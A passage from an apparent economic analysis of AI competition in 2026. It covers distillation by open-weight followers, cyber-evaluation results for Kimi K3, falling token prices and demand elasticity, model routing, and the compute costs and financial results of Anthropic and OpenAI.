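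Within a week, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The institutes also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

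In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink, but the institutes' results are consistent with his estimate.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness on the hardest tasks. This is plausible, because a student model can learn only from the answers its developer collected. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards against writing exploits switched off, but the public versions have them on. A follower would therefore find attacks especially hard to copy, and the lag may be longer in cyber tasks than in ordinary office work. But safeguards can't explain GLM-5.2's result on PortBench,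 which tests ordinary programming.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, shows how a follower advances in steps. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training. Moonshot announced it on 23 October, and it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts its lag at 93 days and that of Amazon's open-weight model Ergo at 177 days.

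DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash competes on cost. Released on 10 September 2026, it has an average price of $0.20 per million tokens, 74% less than its predecessor, and needs about a quarter less fast memory. These figures come from a report by the investment bank Jefferies, summarised in 李's *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降*. Jefferies considers V4.1 Flash an attempt to improve efficiency more than intelligence. Such a model takes easier work from the leader without matching the leader's best model, so it reduces the leader's monthly profit but not its lead.

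A low price per token can exaggerate the saving. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven tests and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. A leader can also distil its own models into cheaper ones.

Jefferies also names smaller companies that have entered the rankings. Four new developers joined Artificial Analysis's list of 14 leading models in September, and one of them, Sapiens AI of Singapore, had raised only about $20 million in total. Some newcomers build on open models instead of training everything from scratch. Jefferies thinks entering the market has become cheaper, but having the best model is still expensive.

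### Accusations of copying

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost only $1.5 million. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

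Google also alleges that one party sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to reveal how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. At 10,000 tokens each, 100,000 answers would total a billion tokens, a quarter of what the R1 example needed.

Anthropic and Google both compete with the developers they might want to restrain. Large-scale use of a model does not by itself prove that anyone trained on its answers. Anthropic's accusation predates K3 by several months, so it cannot establish how Moonshot trained that model. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could account for everything these companies have achieved. A model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and the follower has to build the tasks and pay for that training itself.

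### What a short lead costs the leader

A leader pays for research and a large training run, and followers get part of the benefit without sharing the cost. Economists call this a free-rider problem. If the leader expects to lose money, it may not start the run, even though customers would gain more from the model than it costs.

Suppose a run costs $2 billion, including the research behind it, and earns $400 million a month more than the leader could charge once followers draw level. It breaks even after five months. The measured lags fall on both sides of that point:

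| Lead | Where a lag of this length appears | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count | −$800 million |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | −$400 million |
| 6 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | +$400 million |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | +$1.2 billion |
| 10 months | Upper end of the range on private tests | +$2 billion |

The leader loses money on this run if customers want short tasks like those in public tests. It makes a profit if they want an agent that works for hours on unfamiliar code, because the longer lags are more relevant to that work.

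The example assumes the extra profit stops the day a follower catches up, though some customers will take time to switch. If half the extra profit lasted another four months, a four-month lead would earn $2.4 billion and the run would pay for itself. But a partial substitute can take customers before it catches up. If the extra profit fell steadily from $400 million to nothing over eight months, the leader would collect only $1.6 billion.

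The first rival to catch up may be another closed developer rather than a follower with a cheap model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, dates the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to 30 days after Fable 5. A closed competitor can end a lead sooner than Moonshot does, but it has its own large costs to recover and less reason to sell at the cost of inference.

### What limits copying

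A follower that depends on distillation needs a leader to copy. If the leaders stopped advancing, their imitators would eventually learn all they could from the existing models and would then have to pay for larger runs and riskier research themselves. They could do some of this, and DeepSeek has contributed methods that other laboratories use. But a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would advance more slowly without better models to distill, and whoever moved ahead again would stay ahead for longer.

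Leaders can also make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts, selling their best model only to selected customers, or keeping it for internal use. Restricting sales reduces revenue but may be worth it. Suppose it lengthened the lead in the example from four months to eight. The leader would do better than under open sale if it still earned more than $200 million a month, and it would break even at $250 million.

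Some developers will get around restrictions on distillation, because a few billion tokens are easy to collect through many accounts, and Jefferies expects that nobody can block distillation completely. Once a follower publishes its model's parameters, the original leader loses all control over further copying. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full probabilities, so a developer who distills the follower's model gets a better training signal than the follower got from the original. A leader can avoid this by keeping its model internal, but then it has to recover the model's cost without sales, for example by using the model to speed up its own research.

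Serving a strong model also takes many chips. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Storing all the parameters at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's small share limits what Moonshot can serve itself, but it protects leading American developers much less from Moonshot's published models, because American hosting companies can run those models on American chips.

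A chip shortage does more to delay the follower's next training run. EconoTimes reports that US limits on computing power might push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November 2026 into 2027 and could also delay Moonshot's next model. In the example, an extra two months of lead is worth $800 million to the leader.

### Stopping the frontier or slowing it

A shorter lead reduces how much a leader can afford to spend on a training run. If a lead earns $400 million a month, eight months would pay for a $3.2 billion run and four months would pay for a $1.6 billion run. A leader that expects the shorter lead would halve its budget but still have reason to train a better model.

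Better methods lower the cost of a new capability, so a developer with half the budget can afford it once that cost has halved. This takes about eight months if efficiency triples each year, and under five if it rises sixfold. If a permanent fall in the lead from eight months to four halved the leader's budget, it would therefore cause a one-time delay to the frontier of less than a year.

A lead that kept shrinking would do more damage. If it halved every year and monthly profit stayed the same, the affordable budget would halve too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 1.5-fold annually, compared with threefold on a constant budget. Effective compute would stop growing only if the budget shrank as fast as efficiency improved.

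This calculation is too optimistic if money for research dries up along with money for training, because the same profits pay for the research that produces better methods. Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy the leaders' ideas, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If leaders ran fewer experiments because their lead was shorter, efficiency would improve more slowly for everyone, and the delay would last longer than the five to eight months calculated above.

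## What customers pay for the strongest models

In 2026, the average price of AI tokens roughly halved and usage kept growing fast, but American businesses' spending on tokens stopped rising for two months. These figures help test the argument's fourth premise, that most customers do not need the strongest model. Even if that is true, the leading developers could be unharmed as long as the minority who do need the strongest model pay enough for it.

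### Price, usage and spending

Total spending on tokens is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. As with coal, a lower price raises the total only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. For large changes, this elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in usage divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. Suppose the price falls to a quarter of its old level:

| Usage | Spending | Elasticity |
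|---|---|---|
| Triples | falls by 25% | 0.79 |
| Quadruples | stays the same | 1 |
| Grows sixfold | rises by 50% | 1.29 |

Usage rises in every row, but sellers' revenue rises only in the last one. Revenue can therefore fall even when customers use many more tokens.

"Price" can mean the list price of one model, the lowest price of a given capability, or the average that customers pay across all their tokens. The average changes when customers switch models, even if every list price stays the same. An index from the data company Silicon Data measures the average price per million tokens, weighted by volume. In June 2026, *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) reported that this index had doubled since late 2025. The average probably rose because customers had moved to stronger models. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, described the index as total spending and called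 the rise the Jevons paradox in action, but the index does not show how much customers spent in total.

Software agents complicate the average price further. An agent sends the model the same long instructions and files at every step, and providers store this repeated text and charge much less to reuse it, which is called caching. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and stored input costs a tenth of that. If the stored share rises from half to 90%, the average price of input falls from $2.75 to $0.95 per million tokens, even though no provider has cut its prices. The extra tokens are mostly text the model has already processed, so some of the growth in usage and some of the fall in the average price come from the same change in how people use models.

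### Falling prices and the 2026 price war

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that customers paid on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, barely changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers were switching to stronger models. On a test index that runs from 0 to 1, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 in a year.

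Over the same period, Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, reports in *The tokenmaxxing comedown* that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. If they paid about the same average price as OpenRouter's users, nearly all of this growth came from using more tokens. A lower price per token cannot explain the growth, but a lower price for a given level of capability can, because each dollar bought a much better model.

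In early 2026 some companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president questioned whether the money had brought customers anything useful. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards of token use in May.

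Then developers began cutting prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% at the end of July, three days after Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3, according to 许超 (2026) in *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Anthropic announced cuts in August. Mills reports that on 22 September OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna that cost large customers half as much as the old ones, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

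Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that Silicon Data's index fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell by 48% from its February peak of $1.22. Phillips's sources attributed the fall to price cuts, caching and customers switching to cheaper models. An index's level depends heavily on whose purchases it includes. Ramp put Anthropic's average price at $0.90 in early September, while another company, Ornn, put it above $1.70 in mid-September.

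Competition had been increasing for years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures it by summing the squares of developers' percentage market shares. This sum fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Two equal competitors would give 5,000, and five would give 2,000.

### Whether cheaper tokens raised spending

Mills's September article relied on a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that falling prices were increasing total spending. The firm's strategist Frank Flight had made this case in August in *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), which cited a 40% fall in Silicon Data's index since the end of June and Ramp's spending figures for July. Ramp's figures showed that AI spending per employee had risen in one month by 49% among the top 1% of firms, by 25% among the top 10%, and by 9% at the median firm.

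The timing weakens this inference. OpenAI made its 80% cut only in the last days of July, so it can hardly have caused July's spending. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also new in July, and customers may have spent more to try a better model.

Ramp's later figures showed that spending on tokens was flat in August and September while usage rose, which Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian said had never happened before. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that AI spending reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65% higher than in September, while the average price per million tokens had fallen by 21% in a month. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, published on 30 November, wrote that usage had surged and growth in spending had slowed sharply.

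| Period | Average price per token | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | roughly flat | rose steeply | up 13-fold |
| August and September 2026 | falling | rising | flat |
| October 2026 | down 21% | up about 29% | up 1.65% |

(The top row combines OpenRouter's prices with Ramp's spending, and the 29% is the growth in tokens that October's other two figures imply.)

The September and November reports are consistent, because Citadel Securities used data up to July and the slowdown began in August. October's figures imply an elasticity of about 1.07, so the extra usage barely offset the lower price. The true elasticity was probably lower, because usage would have grown somewhat even at constant prices. If token usage would have grown by 10% anyway, the elasticity was about 0.67, and the price cuts reduced spending below what it would otherwise have been.

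Demirer and colleagues reached a similar result with a better method. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, at prices that change from day to day. By comparing hosts of the same model, the researchers separated the effect of price from that of quality and estimated an elasticity just above 1. Part of that response comes from customers switching hosts, which does not increase total demand, so a price cut by every host at once would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run, though their estimate cannot include uses that take a year to build.

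*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower estimate of price sensitivity. Across 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. This estimate is less informative because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. Buyers who pay more for quality make demand look insensitive to price, even if they would respond strongly to a price cut on the model they already use.

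### What the data cover

| Data | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Payments by more than 85,000 US businesses | Consumers and other countries |
| OpenRouter | Tokens sent through one service to hundreds of models | Subscriptions and purchases directly from developers |
| Microsoft Azure, used by Demirer and colleagues | Firms' token use from July 2023 to June 2025 | Most closed models except those of OpenAI and xAI |
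| Silicon Data's index | Average price, weighted by volume | The number of tokens and total spending |

Ramp's customers are more likely than most companies to be start-ups or technology firms. *Витрати на штучний інтелект на одного працівника в провідних компаніях США впали* (Сизов, 2026) reports that about 56% of these customers paid for AI in August 2026, while 22% of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used it. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, who can switch models easily, and programming made up about half of its recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data.

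Ramp also revises its recent figures as late payments arrive. It first estimated that the top 1% of firms spent about $7,400 per employee in July, then raised this to about $8,000 and, in the November figures in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), to $9,873. The revisions also increased the fall in August from 9.7% to 13%. By October the same group was spending about $10,200 per employee, slightly more than in July. Kharazian told Phillips in November that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most, but in October their spending rose by 9% while that of the top 10% was roughly flat. Four months of volatile data are not enough to tell whether the heaviest users have reached a limit or paused while prices fell.

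### What the best models cost and earn

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices on 19 June 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 1.20 | 4.10 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral, open-weight) | 0.50 | 1.50 |

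Opus cost about six times as much as GLM-5.2 for output, and GPT-5.5 cost 20 times as much as Mistral Large. Measured ability does not explain all of this premium. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. The models may differ in ways the tests don't measure, or buyers may care about privacy, support and reputation.

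The expensive models earn most of the money. Early in September, the models Ramp counts as frontier (Opus, Fable and Sol) supplied 45% of the tokens that businesses bought, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, but they accounted for 67.7% of that month's spending. The average frontier token therefore cost about 2.6 times as much as the average token from other models. In October, after the price cuts and with OpenAI's Astra added to the group, the frontier share of spending rose to 69.5%. Miessler's guess that ordinary models suffice for 95% of real use may be right as a share of tasks, but it is a poor guide to revenue.

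Customers were less willing to pay for the very best model. Fable 5, the strongest model on the market when it came out, cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp concluded that Fable had revealed an upper bound on what businesses would pay for performance.

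One month is a short test, since companies need time to try a new model and rebuild their software around it. Most customers who passed over Fable also kept buying from Anthropic, often choosing Opus, which is expensive too. But the result still suggests that *m*, the extra monthly profit from having the best model, can be small even when frontier models as a group earn a lot.

### Which tasks justify the premium

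Demirer and colleagues compared the models that people chose for different kinds of work in late 2025. People used the strongest models for programming, with an average score of 0.51, followed by science at 0.47, trivia at 0.37 and translation at 0.32. They paid $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. Most tokens came from models well below the best. The 90th percentile score was about 0.6, while the strongest available model scored more than 0.7.

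Many people paid extra for quality. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still processed about 45% more tokens. But at the extreme, GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens and had very little use.

The price of a token matters less than the cost of a finished task, which includes the time people spend checking the result. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while a frontier model costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time, with the same chance of success on every attempt. If a program can check the answer for free, the cheap model costs $3.33 per success and the frontier model $12.50. If an engineer spends $50 worth of time on each check, those costs rise to $170 and $75, respectively.

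Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gave extra training to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The trained model fully passed 15 of 100 legal tasks for $84, while Claude Opus passed 14 for $954, about eleven times as much. But if a lawyer spent $50 worth of time checking each answer, the cost per passed task would be $339 with Kimi and $425 with Opus, a much smaller difference. Neither model is good enough for this work, and a far better one would be worth far more. With the same checking, a model that cost ten times as much as Opus but passed 80 tasks would bring the cost per passed task down to $182.

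Long agent tasks resemble the second case, because errors compound over many steps and a person may need hours to find what went wrong. In security, a cheaper model may not be a substitute. Kimi K3 would not have been useful for that work at any price, because it never gained full control in the Chrome tests run by the British and American institutes.

### Sending easy work to small models

A company does not have to choose one model for everything. It can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model, which is called routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the saving depends on the ratio of the two prices and on the share of requests that really need the expensive model. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much and 10% of requests are hard, the bill falls to

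0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

of what it would cost to use the frontier model for everything. The frontier model still takes 69% of the remaining bill, but its developer has lost 90% of its former sales to this customer.

Few firms divided their work this finely before 2026. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly experimenting.

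Cost pressure changed this in 2026. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults that steered employees away from frontier models and towards OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. A default is a crude kind of routing because it doesn't depend on how hard each request is. Often the same developer makes both models, so it keeps the customer at a lower margin.

Open-weight models have taken a larger share of traffic on OpenRouter than in the wider business market. Their share there rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as developers adopted a closed coding model from xAI. In September 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter after its traffic rose 172% in a week. 许超 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate, based partly on OpenRouter's data, that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December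 2025, while demand for frontier models had grown half as fast.

Only 6.4% of the Ramp customers that bought AI in August used platforms that offer open-weight models. In June, these firms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median buyer, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. At that time, heavy users were adding cheap models to expensive ones. The developers' own cheaper models seem to have reduced what businesses paid per token more than open-weight models did.

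### When a model is good enough

When AI first becomes able to do a task, sometimes only the newest models can do it, and customers pay a premium for them. Some months later, cheaper models can do it too, and the premium disappears. This has already happened with translation and may be happening with much routine programming.

The premium for the strongest models depends on how much valuable new work each advance makes possible. Suppose a year of progress lets models do new tasks on which customers would spend $60 billion a year, and cheaper models take four months to catch up on each one. At any moment, only the tasks from the past four months need the newest models, and customers spend on them at a rate of $20 billion a year. If the lag shrinks to two months, that spending falls to $10 billion a year. If models keep improving but make no new work possible, the spending falls to zero within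 four months, however large the total market is.

Some customers stay longer than this suggests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. They argue that the model was the first to solve a problem these users had, and that the users then built their software around it. But most had still left, and Kharazian describes billions of dollars moving from one provider to another when a new model appears.

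Kharazian reports that 1% of firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, and that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department in October. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month. Slok cited the Jevons paradox in June, but by October was arguing that demand for computing might be unlimited only when computing is almost free.

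The clearest sign of new work in Ramp's data is customer support, which rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer support teams to prefer cheap, fast models. If they do, the largest new use in Ramp's data will increase the number of tokens sold but do little to pay for the next frontier model.

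## Where the investment and the computing power go

The argument's fifth premise is that larger training runs stop paying for themselves, so funding for them runs out. Investment in AI was still heavy in 2026, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about 80% more capital spending than in 2025. But most of that money buys data centres, which a company can use to answer customers' requests without ever training a larger model. MacroMicro, a provider of economic data, points out that cheap Chinese models could reduce what American developers charge without reducing total demand for compute.

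### How a laboratory divides its compute

A laboratory uses its chips for experiments, for the final run that produces each model (pretraining and then reinforcement learning), and for inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. The final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 accounted for less than half of the $5 billion, and most of the rest went to experiments.

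On 26 October, Anthropic gave newer figures in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that compute went to research and development and probably less than a third to serving customers. Research therefore took at least about $4.5 billion, and serving customers probably took less than $3 billion.

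The final training runs were a small part of Anthropic's compute bill for those six months. At the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for V3, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of the bill, and most of the company's 2026 models took less compute than that. Large runs may use chips less efficiently than DeepSeek's did, and some runs fail, but even ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would make up less than a fifth of the bill.

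The leading American developers have not published what share of a final run is reinforcement learning for their current models, so that share is harder to estimate. The categories also overlap. During reinforcement learning, a model writes a great many attempts, which is inference done for training. Anthropic also uses Claude for its own research, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI improves its own successors. A laboratory that managed this could use almost any number of extra chips to run AI researchers, even if it never trained a larger model.

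### Why the largest run can grow more slowly than the stock of chips

Suppose a company has 2.5 times as many chips each year, but devotes a smaller share of them to its largest run:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Share used by the largest run | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Compute in the largest run | 10 | 15 | 25 |

In two years the company's compute grows more than sixfold, while its largest training run grows 2.5-fold. The largest run's share of compute might fall because customers are using more tokens, because the company is training more models of different sizes, or because its researchers have more ideas to test.

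Rapid progress in methods is another reason. Suppose a company wants its next model ready by a fixed date, and it has to settle on its methods when the run begins. A longer run performs more operations, but it has to start earlier, with worse methods. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length d produces effective compute proportional to

d × e^(−gd)

The best length for a training run, in years, is d = 1/g, where g is the natural log of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples each year, g is 1.10 and the best run lasts about 11 months. If it rises sixfold, g is 1.79 and the best run lasts under 7 months. On the same chips, the shorter run uses about 40% fewer operations. Developers can avoid some of this reduction by continuing to pretrain an existing model. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic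 do so.

A company can also enlarge its biggest run without buying anything. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of its 2026 models took less than a fifteenth of that. At DeepSeek's price, the larger run would cost $2.4 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. It is therefore hard to infer how much money is available from the size of the largest run, or the size of the next run from capital spending.

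### Whether each model earns back its cost

AI companies can lose money even when every model they train is profitable. Dario Amodei explained how in an August 2025 conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, using invented figures. Each model earns twice what it cost, in the year after the company trains it, and the next model costs ten times as much:

| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
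|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | nothing | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

More generally, if a model costs F and earns v × F, and its successor costs k × F, the company's profit for the year is (v − k) × F. It loses money whenever k is greater than v. With v at 2, it would turn a profit if each model cost less than twice as much as the one before. On this view, a growing loss means that the company is spending more on new models.

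The conclusion depends on which costs F includes. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably earned less, after the cost of serving it, than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the months before its launch. GPT-5's successors presumably benefited from some of that research, so charging all of it to GPT-5 makes the model look less profitable than it was. But a company that has to keep doing research can't ignore the cost of it.

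The other difficulty is that v may not stay at 2 once the company stops growing. A developer that cuts its research gives its rivals time to catch up and compete on price, as Thomaaas argued. If v fell to 0.8, the model would no longer cover its cost, and slower growth wouldn't make the company profitable.

Anthropic's finances allow a rough test of Amodei's account. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's compute expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned about $2.04 billion in the last quarter, or 0.69 times its compute expense. That makes the expense about $3 billion for the quarter and $7.3 billion for the year. In the first half of 2026, revenue minus the compute used to serve customers was more than $13.3 billion, at least 1.8 times the compute expense for all of 2025, when the company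 did much of the work on those models. This omits salaries, marketing and whatever cloud partners keep, all of which are large, but for compute the figures fit Amodei's account well.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results in 2026

OpenAI's results are much worse. In this table, the first-quarter figures are what remains after subtracting Anthropic's second quarter from its first half:

| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
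|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | 4.7 | −1.7 | 1.40 |
| Anthropic, second | 11.6 | +1.0 | 2.08 |
| Anthropic, third | 17.0 | −0.6 | 1.72 |
| OpenAI, second | about 6.7 | −10.1 | |
| OpenAI, third | 10.0 | −10.9 | |

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter loss mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice. The short-notice compute made up about half of the company's compute bill for the quarter, and the company said it was significantly more expensive than compute under its long contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same compute under a long contract would have cost about $1.7 billion less, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

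In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Whether that forecast was right depends on how profit is defined. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the profit at about $2.5 billion before stock-based pay and the donation charges, a margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. Nolan also reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices cancelled only about a tenth of the growth Anthropic would otherwise have had. The $600 million does not include business it lost to cheaper rivals.

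OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. But revenue grew by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 of extra cost for each extra dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss excludes stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. In 2025 the company reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

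The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full. That method would make OpenAI's revenue about 40% higher but would not reduce its losses.

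Training larger models is only one reason for those losses. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week and a little over 100 million pay, so OpenAI also bears the cost of serving the rest for free. Investors have tolerated the losses so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public listing until 2027. Anthropic is more informative about the fifth premise, because it has trained frontier models for a year while coming close to paying for its own research.

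### Commitments for later years

Both companies' future costs depend on contracts they have already signed. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. About $378 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute at that level of spending, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, nearly three times its third-quarter rate. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

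Anthropic can survive a bad year because, by Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Tully worries more about how rigid the company's commitments are. Seven of its computing contracts total $630 billion, and Anthropic has to pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

Once such a contract commits a company to paying for chips whether or not it uses them, the only added costs of a training run are electricity and whatever the chips would otherwise have earned. If rivals with cheaper models took the company's customers, some of its chips would sit idle, and a very large run would cost less to attempt than before. The shortage of money predicted in the fifth premise would therefore be delayed until the contracts ended or the company could no longer pay.

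### Capital spending and the Jefferies reports

The companies that own most of the data centres, often called hyperscalers, have spent more each year:

| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026, Jefferies in July | $695 billion |
| 2026, the companies' plans by late October | up to $740 billion |
| 2027, Jefferies in July | $870 billion |
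| 2027, forecast that Jefferies quoted in October | $993 billion |

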